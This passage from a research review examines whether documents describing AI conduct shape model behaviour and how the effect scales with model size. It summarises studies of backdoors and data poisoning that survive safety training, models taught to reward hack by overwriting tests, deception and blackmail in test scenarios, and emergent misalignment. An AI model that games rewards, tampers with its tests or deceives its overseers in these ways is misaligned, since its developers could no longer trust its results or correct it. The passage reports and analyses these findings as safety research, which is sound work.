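The results no longer rise steadily with size. Dilution could explain the drop at 4 billion parameters, where the same documents were mixed with more text, but not the low result at 0.6 billion, where their share was highest. Larger models' greater ability to learn could explain the initial rise, and dilution could explain the later fall. Chance is at least as plausible, because these are also single runs. The middle model's 20.8% is more than twice its best result in the main runs, which used roughly ten times as many documents.

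With 250 documents, none of the models tested showed the behaviour after post-training. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to implant a gibberish backdoor at every model size, but they measured it without the same post-training. A constant number of documents may therefore be enough to teach a simple behaviour but not to make a more demanding one last.

### Behaviour taught during fine-tuning

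The best-known study of persistence, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), taught models a backdoor with examples instead of descriptive documents. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) notes that this training took place entirely after pretraining, through fine-tuning on a large amount of data. Safety training on clean examples did not reliably remove the backdoor. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor also survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies.

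Those results show that safety training can leave a well-learned behaviour in place. They are weaker evidence about the Tarrow documents, which mostly describe the behaviour and which a model would read among billions of other tokens. Before safety training starts, fine-tuning on many examples can make a model show a behaviour almost every time. Documents in pretraining may produce only a slight tendency, which a smaller change would remove.

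Behaviour taught by examples doesn't always last longer in larger models. In Zhan and colleagues' baseline experiments, later training on clean data reduced the rate of one such behaviour from 100% to 7% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in a 30-billion-parameter model from a newer generation.

Studies of forgetting in general also disagree about the effect of model size. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, smaller models forgot more, although mixing 1% of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data reduced this. By contrast, *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites work by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more domain knowledge and reasoning ability during a series of fine-tuning tasks. Differences in what was measured may explain some of the disagreement.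 A larger model can lose more points on a knowledge test because it started with a higher score, even while it remains better at predicting text in general.

### Returning to pretrained behaviour

Persistence can also work against a developer, because if what a larger model learned in pretraining is harder to change, behaviour added later may be easier to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, tested this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite.

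In the larger models, the desired behaviour declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues interpret the fast phase as a rebound towards pretrained behaviour and the slow phase as resistance to moving beyond it. They saw the same pattern in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and the rebound was stronger after more pretraining. Both results are consistent with the view that scale strengthens the prior.

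However, the second round of fine-tuning directly taught the opposite behaviour. Larger models learn faster from each example, so their scores might have declined faster even without any pull from pretraining. The later slowdown is some evidence for such a pull, but scores also tend to level off as they approach their limit. Further training on unrelated text would be a better test, because it would not push the model toward either behaviour.

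Another experiment by Ji and colleagues showed no sign of a size trend. They saved each model at three points during fine-tuning, then compared the loss when training it back towards an earlier point with the loss when training it forward. The loss was lower when training back in every case, as their theory predicts. But the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model showed a larger difference than the 7-billion-parameter one in only four of nine comparisons.

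The theory treats a language model as a data compressor, since better predictions allow a shorter encoding of the text. When new training data disturb the model, its fit to a small dataset should worsen much faster than its fit to a large one:

(change in fit to small set) / (change in fit to large set) ∝ (size of large set) / (size of small set)

Ji and colleagues compare the effect of further training on what a model learned earlier to a force pulling on two springs in series, where the softer spring stretches more. If a model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 1 billion in post-training, the pretraining data is 5,900 times as large, so later training should disturb what the model learned in post-training far more than what it learned in pretraining.

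By this reasoning, the behaviour taught by a few thousand Tarrow documents would resist later training very weakly, even if the documents were part of the pretraining data. It would last better if much of the surrounding text already showed assistants admitting doubt. But the derivation treats the model as an ideal compressor of all the data together, so it ignores the order in which the model reads them. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. Ji and colleagues leave measuring whether the effect grows with parameter count to future work, so their results from three Qwen models are only suggestive on that point.

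A model can return to earlier behaviour without losing the knowledge behind the new behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied small models trained on text from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned on text from the same grammar with some rules removed. The models soon stopped producing the patterns that depended on those rules, but their internal representations of them faded only after much longer fine-tuning.

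A recall test after post-training could therefore give a misleading forecast for the Tarrow documents, because a model might still describe the habit correctly long after it stopped showing it.

### Cued and uncued behaviour

Larger models may not keep a broad disposition as they keep a backdoor, though this is an argument rather than an experimental finding. Clean post-training doesn't contain the backdoor's cue, so a backdoored model already behaves as the training examples require, and the examples put little direct pressure on the hidden behaviour. A broad disposition, by contrast, appears on ordinary prompts, where training can correct it.

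Reinforcement learning makes the difference easy to count, because it can only penalise behaviour that the model actually produces. In expectation,

corrections = number of replies × rate of the behaviour on training prompts

After post-training, Hu and colleagues' models showed the behaviour in at most 0.06% of replies to prompts without the cue. At that rate, 10,000 replies would include at most 6 that training could penalise, compared with 2,000 for a disposition that appeared in 20% of replies.

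Model size could affect backdoors and broad dispositions differently. A larger model may distinguish more sharply between prompts with and without the cue, so the backdoor would show up in even fewer of the replies that later training could correct. But a larger model may learn to correct a broad disposition faster, as it does with other things it learns from examples. Evidence that backdoors persist better in larger models would then be a poor guide to dispositions, which could even persist less as models get larger.

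Post-training also has to conflict with the disposition to correct it. It will reinforce what the Tarrow documents taught if the example conversations show an assistant that admits doubt when it should, but will work against it if human graders prefer confident answers. Model size alone doesn't determine which happens.

Zhang and colleagues' results complicate the distinction between cued and uncued behaviour. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on data containing 0.1% inserted text, then post-trained them as assistants on clean data. The models kept an uncued bias towards one product over another, or towards the wrong answer to a factual comparison. They also kept two of the three cued behaviours (backdoors), but not the third, which was complying with harmful requests.

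A cue is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for persistence. Whether later training covers the behaviour may matter more. General example conversations probably include few comparisons of the particular products, so training on them would not remove that bias even though no cue hides it. Safety training includes refusals of harmful requests, and its effect may carry over to prompts with the cue. If so, later training is more likely to change a disposition like Tarrow's than a bias about printers, because uncertain questions come up constantly in post-training.

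A broad behaviour can also fade without direct correction. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) studied two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to take harmful, self-interested actions in test scenarios. One version was only fine-tuned, while the other was first midtrained on documents about the philosophy. Both then received further training on generic instructions unrelated to the behaviour.

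At worst, the version without midtraining lost 88% of the improvement, and the version with midtraining lost 39%. The original model wrote the answers to those generic instructions, which may have carried some of its old habits. Midtraining on documents seems to have made the behaviour more durable, but each result comes from a single run at one model size. The behaviour remained when de la Fuente and Conmy mixed similar generic examples into the fine-tuning from the start instead of adding them afterwards.

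The behaviour Hu and colleagues implanted is a fixed string, and they say it is an open question whether behaviours that a model can't reduce to a memorized string would last as well. They expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in much larger models, but they have not tested any, and they don't know whether persistence follows any known scaling law for capabilities. They also did not include a midtraining stage, which is where a developer would be most likely to put the Tarrow documents.

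## Does the trend hold for broad dispositions?

There is no clear evidence that training on documents shifts broad dispositions more in larger models. Hu, Wright and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained Anthropic models of several sizes on documents about an AI system that cheats to earn rewards. After training, larger models reasoned more about rewards, but their cheating did not rise steadily with size. The other main experiments with documents about AI conduct used one model size each. Misbehaviour taught by examples does seem to increase with size, although most of the increase occurs in models with about 200 billion parameters or more.

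### Documents about cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes it. For this 2025 study, a language model wrote two sets of documents about Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. One set describes Claude as hacking its reward whenever it can, and the other describes it as never doing so. Neither set contains an example of hacking.

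The researchers used models from an internal series labelled by size, from S to XL, plus a separate Haiku model, but they give no parameter counts. Each model trained for three epochs on one of the sets, which had about 150 million tokens for the hacking Claude and 92 million for the honest one. The test tasks then tempted the models to cheat. In one, the model had to list likely political donors and was told that the list would be judged only by the number of names and their wealth. The models reasoned in a scratchpad they were told was hidden from oversight. An AI grader checked their replies for hacking and their scratchpads for reasoning about how to maximise reward.

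| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "Claude hacks" | After "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

In the XL model, documents about a hacking Claude raised the log-odds of hacking by 0.7 nats and those of reward-seeking reasoning by 2.8. Reward-seeking reasoning rose more in larger models across the whole series, but hacking followed no such pattern. The hacking documents increased it in every model except L, and documents about an honest Claude reduced it in every model except S. The S model often failed to stay on task, which may explain its result. Hu, Wright and colleagues could not explain the result for L.

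The reasoning measure is closer to recall than the hacking measure, because a model can score on it by repeating what the documents say about Claude's motives. This happened in the S model trained on the honest set, where the grader flagged passages that only restated facts from the documents. A developer who used the smooth trend in reasoning to forecast hacking would have been wrong about the L model. However, hacking was also harder to grade, and the noise could hide a modest trend. Some criteria were vague, such as whether a reply used pretentious language, which an honest reply might also do.

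The effects spread beyond the original tasks. The researchers gave the Haiku models a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers, then tested them on other behaviour. The model trained on the hacking documents agreed more often with users' political views. It also tried to overwrite the tests for its own code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model not trained on them. The researchers ran these further tests only on Haiku, so the results don't show whether the effects spread more widely in larger models.

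A brief search found no 2026 study that trains several model sizes on documents about a broad disposition.

### Beliefs in models of different sizes

Experiments with false facts cover a wider range of sizes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents and tested how firmly the models believed the claims. They usually mixed 40,000 documents about one fact with as many ordinary web pages. To compare sizes, they implanted six false facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

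Larger models believed the facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. Belief was close to its ceiling on open questions and barely changed with size. It rose with size on two harder tests, one where the model chose between the true and false answers and one where it was given detailed accounts of both versions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series showed a similar rise after training on invented conversations instead of documents. Part of the trend may exist because the researchers refined the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which had the strongest beliefs.

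Larger models did not resist the false claims more than smaller ones, at least with about 20 million tokens devoted to each fact. Much firmer priors should have made them resist more. But this was only a limited test of a strong prior, because four of the six facts did not contradict basic knowledge.

Plausibility mattered more consistently than size. A 70-billion-parameter model readily accepted that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival league, but its belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law held up less well under scrutiny. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and the least plausible facts needed the most. For one of these facts, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 with the same amount of training reduced belief on open questions from 80% to 50%.

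Slocum and colleagues could partly predict these differences before training. They measured how much probability the original model gave to the false answer when it had to choose between the two versions. This explained about 60% of the variation in later belief on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility worked much less well. The probability measure takes little enough compute to run at every model size and, unlike a memorization test, directly measures the prior.

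Firm belief in a fact differs from a disposition. The 70-billion-parameter model acted on many of the implanted facts. For example, after learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it was likely to use the wrong temperature when writing oven software. More varied documents made models apply a fact more widely but hardly changed their answers to direct questions about it, so a recall test would not have shown this benefit. The size comparison did not include these practical tasks, and all the implanted claims were facts about the world, not values or habits.

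This evidence suggests that a model would easily believe the Tarrow documents, because an assistant that admits doubt is plausible. But the documents might not make the model hesitate over an ambiguous name in a hospital rota.

### Stories about AI in the training data

Tice and colleagues tested conduct more directly, using the two-option questions that separated familiar from unfamiliar situations. They trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion tokens in midtraining. In the main runs, invented documents about AI systems made up about 1% of the data in both stages, or 5.5 billion tokens. Each matched question had about 2,800 documents describing an AI system in a similar situation. For one other model, they used a keyword filter to remove most text about AI, which cut the pretraining data by about 9%.

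In other versions, they added the documents only during midtraining or only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. The table gives the share of misaligned choices for each version. After post-training, they told the model in the prompt that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Matched, before post-training | Unmatched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
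| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Misaligned AI, final stage only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% | 38.1% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 13.8% | 13.3% |
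| Aligned AI, final stage only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

A model that picked options at random would score 50%. The ordinary model's 44.7% is close to that, so the rise to 50.8% with misaligned documents throughout training could reflect confusion as easily as a worse disposition. Confusion can't explain the 67.2% and 73.5% seen when the same kind of documents came late in training. The rates were similarly high on the unmatched questions.

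The late documents had a larger effect despite totalling 500 million tokens instead of 5.5 billion. This fits the backdoor experiments, in which clean text after the inserted examples weakened the behaviour. The midtraining and final-stage versions used the same 500 million tokens, but these made up 1% of the text in midtraining and half of it in the final stage. Moving aligned documents to the final stage shifted the log-odds on matched questions by a further 2 nats. The effect therefore depended on more than the number of documents, but share and timing changed together, so we can't separate their contributions.

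Post-training, on about 2 million conversations and then on paired replies, reduced the gap from 2.1 nats to 1.6 between the ordinary model and the one trained on aligned documents throughout. The model trained on misaligned documents late in training remained about 0.4 nats worse than the ordinary model. The model trained on them throughout had also been worse than the ordinary model, but was better behaved after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

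The improved behaviour also persisted after later fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment rates stayed near their values at the end of post-training and did not show the rebound towards pretrained behaviour that Ji and colleagues' theory would predict.

Other tests suggest a narrower effect. On a questionnaire about five general personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, the models differed little. The aligned documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference. In another comparison, stories featuring kind AI characters worked much less well than documents about the kinds of decision in the test questions. Perhaps models of this size can't generalise from everyday kindness in fiction to decisions about deception or power. If so, the stories might work better on larger models,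 but testing this would require more than one model size.

The study used a single model size, so it cannot show a trend with scale. It did not repeat the training runs, so its error bars cover variation between prompt wordings but not between runs. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for much larger models.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

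OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with a model the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI systems, roughly 340 million tokens, and a second on as many about misaligned systems. A third version skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason through mathematics, coding and similar problems, without safety training that might mask the effect of the documents.

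On the two-option questions, the version with aligned documents did best of the three and the version with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the unmatched questions. All three versions chose the aligned option much more often than the earlier models had.

The order disappeared in seven chat-based tests. These included tests of compliance with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT conversations, and blackmail in a scenario that gave the model a reason to do it. On five of the seven, aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores. Aligned documents led to less blackmail, while misaligned documents led to better behaviour in situations that called for long-term concern for people's welfare.

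The version trained on documents about aligned AI and the version trained on documents about misaligned AI both scored at least as well on all seven tests as the version trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that either set may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, however the AI in the documents behaved. Without the run on misaligned documents, the improvement would have looked like evidence that a model learns good conduct from documents about aligned AI.

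In the agentic tests, the model could secretly break rules in some tasks and could pass some coding problems only by cheating. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

The two studies differ in too many ways besides model size to show that the documents have less influence on larger models.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Size of o4-mini, parameter count not given |
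| Pretraining | 500 billion tokens of web text | OpenAI's standard pretraining |
| Invented documents | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | About 340 million tokens after pretraining |
| Share of the text in that stage | 1%, or 50% in the final stage | 100% |
| Practice with multiple-choice questions | 1 billion tokens in midtraining | Not reported for midtraining |
| Comparison model | Ordinary pretraining and midtraining | No extra midtraining stage |
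| Post-training | Conversations and paired replies, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
| Misaligned answers without the documents | Common | Much rarer |
| Tests of conduct | Two-option questions and personality questionnaires | The same two-option questions, chat and agentic tasks |

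Several of these differences could shrink the effect even if model size played no role. A model that already behaves well has less room to improve in percentage points, and reasoning before an answer may override the model's first inclination. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that inserting them earlier might work better.

The comparison within OpenAI's study is more informative than the comparison between the two studies. With the same documents and the same model, OpenAI found a difference on similar questions but no consistent difference on more realistic tasks. Tice and colleagues did not use such tasks because their models were not capable enough. A 6.9-billion-parameter model might have shown the same narrow effect if it could have attempted them.

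### Does post-training make the effect negligible?

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that text about AI has little effect on finished systems. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers, and some critics worried that publishing it could make real systems more likely to do the same. Tice and colleagues later drew some of their test questions from the scenario.

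The group thinks pretraining has a minor influence on how an assistant behaves. Claude behaves mostly like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, although its pretraining data contain many stories about dangerous robots. The group expects post-training to matter even more in future, and cites an analysis suggesting that training on reasoning would grow from 1–10% of compute to 50% in 2026. It concedes that it has no formal argument linking a share of compute to a share of the model's values.

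Its main experimental evidence is the study of reward-hacking documents. The model saw those documents together at the end of pretraining, where they had much more influence than web pages scattered through the training data would. Realistic post-training then removed most of their effect. The Haiku model practically stopped overwriting tests, and its extra deception disappeared under all but one form of post-training.

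Hu, Wright and colleagues still found slight increases in reward hacking after every form of post-training, though some may have been chance. In a further experiment, they trained models to be helpful until almost no reward-seeking reasoning was visible, then put them in a setting that rewarded hacking. Models trained on the hacking documents showed much more reward-seeking reasoning there than the others. The documents had influenced later learning, even though an ordinary test beforehand would have found hardly any effect.

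Tice and colleagues' results partly address the objection. After post-training, models trained on their aligned documents made misaligned choices 9.3% of the time, compared with 33.5% without those documents. The effect of the harmful stories that worried the critics depended on timing. Misaligned documents spread throughout training, as web text would be, led to better behaviour after post-training, while those introduced late led to worse behaviour. Removing ordinary discussion of AI lowered the misalignment rate after post-training from 33.5% to 27.7% on matched questions, so that discussion had a small but measurable influence.

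Their post-training was also a fairly weak test of the objection because it included no reinforcement learning and its safety examples mainly concerned harmful requests rather than deception or power-seeking. OpenAI's model had heavier training on reasoning, and its versions no longer differed on most chat and agentic tests. This result fits the AI Futures Project's expectations better, although the documents may never have affected behaviour in those settings.

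If developers spend a growing share of their compute on post-training, documents could influence each new system less, even if adding parameters strengthened their influence. A trend measured before post-training would then predict the wrong direction of change for the assistant people use.

### Broad misbehaviour taught by examples

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws. Researchers have studied it in a wider range of model sizes than the document experiments cover, but the training data contain examples of the bad behaviour rather than descriptions of it.

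Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code. They also fine-tuned copies on secure code, to control for damage that any fine-tuning might do. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings on subjects such as power, harm and betrayal, and an AI grader scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The gap in the next table is the score after secure code minus the score after insecure code, averaged over two training runs for the open models.

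| Model | Parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 billion (an outside estimate) | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.0 |

Across all 13 models, size and gap had a correlation of 0.67 (p = 0.012), and the smallest models had gaps near zero. GPT-OSS-20B reversed the pattern, scoring better after insecure code than after secure code. If the models were independent, the correlation would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.89, but two of them are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Those two have the same number of parameters, yet one gap is twice the other.

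Schreiber and Goldstein propose a threshold at about 200 billion parameters, because only larger open models had a statistically significant gap in both runs. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a larger average gap than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Llama model's two runs differed more, and only one was significant. The threshold could therefore reflect consistency between runs as much as effect size. Learning rates also varied between models, and cutting the rate for GPT-4o to 3% of its default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

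Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Dickson and colleagues (2025) of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which found a correlation of −0.63 that was not significant (p = 0.07). They read this as a tendency towards less misalignment in larger models. They argue that it is compatible with their own results, because neither study found much misalignment in that range.

The subject of the training data may matter as much as model size. According to the same paper, Chua and colleagues (2025) found misalignment in about 42% of cases when they trained Qwen3-32B on bad medical advice, compared with 0–9% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The 32-billion-parameter model showed none when trained on insecure code. So a model well below 200 billion parameters can become broadly misaligned if it is trained on suitable examples.

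Schreiber and Goldstein also found a stronger correlation with model size (0.90) when they trained models on bad medical advice, and all 12 of those models became misaligned. However, some of their test sentences concern harm and safety, which reckless medical advice addresses directly. Some of that misalignment is therefore closer to the trained behaviour than to a new disposition in unrelated situations.

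These trends may not carry over to documents that build a new habit. Models that began with higher alignment scores had larger drops, which suggests that training on insecure code weakened existing good behaviour. Larger models could be more prone to that loss without being more influenced by descriptions of conduct. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, all four main versions became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents.

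A fair comparison of documents and examples would also need equal amounts of training text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used both methods to teach compassion for animals, but it trained one model on 5.12 million relevant tokens from documents and the other on 0.19 million from question-and-answer pairs.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models for emergent misalignment repeatedly during training, which allows a comparison that holds model size fixed. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before the broader misalignment appeared. Across runs, the average correlation between task progress and misalignment was only 0.07, though the decline in truthfulness tracked task progress more closely. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment.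 By the end, its misalignment gap had reached 3.1 points.

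## How far can a trend in small models be extended?

Small models predict how much text a larger model will memorize far better than which passages it will memorize. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that a 410-million-parameter model had memorized only 40% of the passages that a 12-billion-parameter model memorized from the same data. Trends in prediction loss often extend further, but some change direction when an experiment holds a different quantity fixed.

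### Which passages will a larger model memorize?

Biderman and colleagues used the Pythia models, which all trained on the same text in the same order. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They used the passages each smaller model memorized to predict which passages the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize, and measured the precision and recall of these predictions. Precision is the share of predicted passages that the large model memorized. Recall, which is unrelated to fact recall here, is the share of the large model's memorized passages that the small model predicted.

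Dividing recall by precision gives the number of passages a small model memorized relative to the large one, shown in the last column.

| Parameters | Precision | Recall | Passages memorized, relative to 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 160 million | 94.8% | 28.9% | 30% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 60% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

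The total number of memorized passages follows a fairly smooth trend with model size, as the log-linear results for other models would suggest. A straight line through the three smallest models, with size on a logarithmic scale, forecasts 85% of the largest model's actual total. That is a decent forecast for a model about 30 times the size of the largest of the three. But that smaller model, with 410 million parameters, had not memorized 60% of the individual passages that the largest model had. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which memorized 90% as many passages as the largest, had not memorized a fifth of the largest model's passages.

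Predictions from small models err mostly by missing passages that larger models memorize. If a small model has memorized a sentence about Tarrow, a larger one almost certainly will too, but a small model's failure to memorize it is only weak evidence that a larger one will also fail. Biderman and colleagues were concerned with private data, where missing a memorized passage is the more serious error, so they advised against using small models to predict what larger ones will memorize.

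Partly trained versions of the 12-billion-parameter model did not help much in predicting its final state. Recall was 50% after about 16% of the training data and passed 90% only after about 86%. An earlier draft reported much higher recall because of an error in the analysis code.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports a more encouraging result for early prediction. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average loss on passages it would eventually memorize separated from the loss on other passages within the first 1% of training. But the sample had only 128 passages, half of them memorized, so telling the two groups apart was much easier than finding rare memorized passages in a whole corpus. The signal also comes from the same model's training, so it does not help extrapolate from a small model to a large one.

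The same study could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that Biderman and colleagues had recorded as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Some of the disagreement between model sizes may therefore be noise in the exact-match test. Forecasting which passages a large model will memorize is still an open problem, according to *Position* (2026).

Similarly, a trend averaged over many document sets could be accurate and still give a developer a poor forecast for their one set of Tarrow documents.

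### What stays fixed as models grow

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted test questions with their answers into pretraining data. They measured influence as the gap in accuracy between the inserted questions and similar ones they had held back. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question produced a gap of 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion. When they instead kept the model at 124 million parameters and enlarged the corpus, the gap produced by 12 copies shrank from 18 points to nothing measurable.

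The next table shows what happened when corpus and model grew together, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Gap with 4 copies | Gap with 12 copies | Gap with 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5.9 points | 14.7 points | 54.2 points |
| 350 million | 11.0 points | 25.2 points | 50.8 points |
| 774 million | 15.6 points | 32.1 points | 46.9 points |
| 1.6 billion | 15.6 points | 30.3 points | 43.3 points |

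With four copies, the influence of the inserted questions seems to grow with model size and then level off, while with 144 copies it seems to shrink. The shrinkage is mostly a ceiling effect. Every model answered 95–96% of the heavily repeated questions correctly, so the gap between these and the held-back questions narrowed as accuracy on the latter rose from 42% to 52%.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a similar dependence on design when they trained models on the same text several times. Repeating text costs something compared with training on the same amount of fresh text. They fitted the extra loss, in bits per byte of text, as

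extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N / U

Here R is the number of passes over the data, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. With four passes over 1 billion unique tokens, z is 0.3 for a model with 100 million parameters and 3 for one with 1 billion, so the extra loss rises from about 0.006 to 0.066. If the larger model gets 10 billion unique tokens instead, z returns to 0.3 and the extra loss to about 0.006.

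Chai and Xiong tested this in three ways:

- Eight models with 14 million to 2 billion parameters trained on the same 1 billion tokens. The best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. The three smallest models showed no clear harm even after 64 passes.
- When the amount of different text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near four at every size on web text.
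- When total training grew in proportion to the model and half of it came from a subset repeated eight times, the cost of repetition on web text was a third lower at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million.

Larger models tolerate repetition less well than smaller ones, about equally well, or slightly better, depending on the experimental design. Without knowing the design, a reader cannot tell which forecast is supported by the finding that "the effect falls with model size".

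### When the better choice changes

Small models can be good guides for choosing between whole training corpora. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets. Across datasets, the losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of 760-million-parameter models, which took 175 times as much compute to train. On some tests, the correlation held even where the small models answered no better than chance, because loss reflects changes in probability too small to change an answer. Even if a small model never shows Tarrow's habit, a change in its probability of showing it might likewise be informative.

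The correlation was weaker for the smallest models on two question sets, including TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. The ten datasets also differed from one another much more than two versions of a corpus would if they differed only in a few thousand documents.

The ranking of two repetition counts can reverse between model sizes. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on a mixture in which 80% of the tokens came from a specialised corpus of 100 million tokens. More passes over this corpus meant longer training. In a 35-million-parameter model, 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24 on text derived from Wikipedia. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 nats lower with 24 passes than with 36.

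The same kind of reversal occurred with mathematical and scientific text, where 16 passes did better than 8 at 50 million parameters but worse at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes did better in all twelve paired runs, by about half a nat on average, with half as much training.

Wang and Kanamori explain the reversals with two opposing effects. Additional training lowers the loss, while repeated exposure to the same text raises it, and the second effect grows faster with model size. Faster learning and dilution could produce a similar reversal for documents about conduct. Descriptions might work better than demonstrations in every model small enough to experiment on, but worse in the model a developer wants to release.

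Results from several small models were a better guide than results from one. Wang and Kanamori used the full loss curves at 35, 50 and 80 million parameters to shortlist three of seven repetition counts for medical text and three for legal text. Both shortlists contained the best of the seven counts at 200 million and at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter model would have raised the loss at 520 million parameters by 0.854 nats on medical text and 2.492 nats on legal text. A developer might likewise use small models to narrow a dozen candidate document sets to three, then test those at a larger size.

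However, Chai and Xiong and Wang and Kanamori all measured prediction loss, not behaviour. Their results make reversals in dispositions plausible but do not demonstrate any.

### Equal shifts from different starting points

A measurement can also show a trend with scale when the documents' influence is the same at every scale. A one-nat shift in log-odds always multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about 2.7, but how much it changes the behaviour's rate depends on the model's starting rate.

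| Rate without the documents | Shift | Rate with the documents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 nat | 2.7% | 1.7 points |
| 30% | 1 nat | 54% | 24 points |
| 30% | 0.5 nats | 41% | 11 points |

Suppose a small model admits doubt in 1% of the cases where it should, and a large model does so in 30% because it is better at noticing when it lacks an answer. A one-nat increase in log-odds would then raise the large model's rate by 14 times as many percentage points as the small model's. Even an increase half as strong in the large model would raise its rate by more than six times as many points. A rising rate may therefore reflect a different starting point rather than a stronger effect of the documents.

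Converting to log-odds does not always remove a trend. In Bordt and colleagues' results, the effect of four copies still rises from 0.24 nats in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, so the choice of units does not fully explain the growth.
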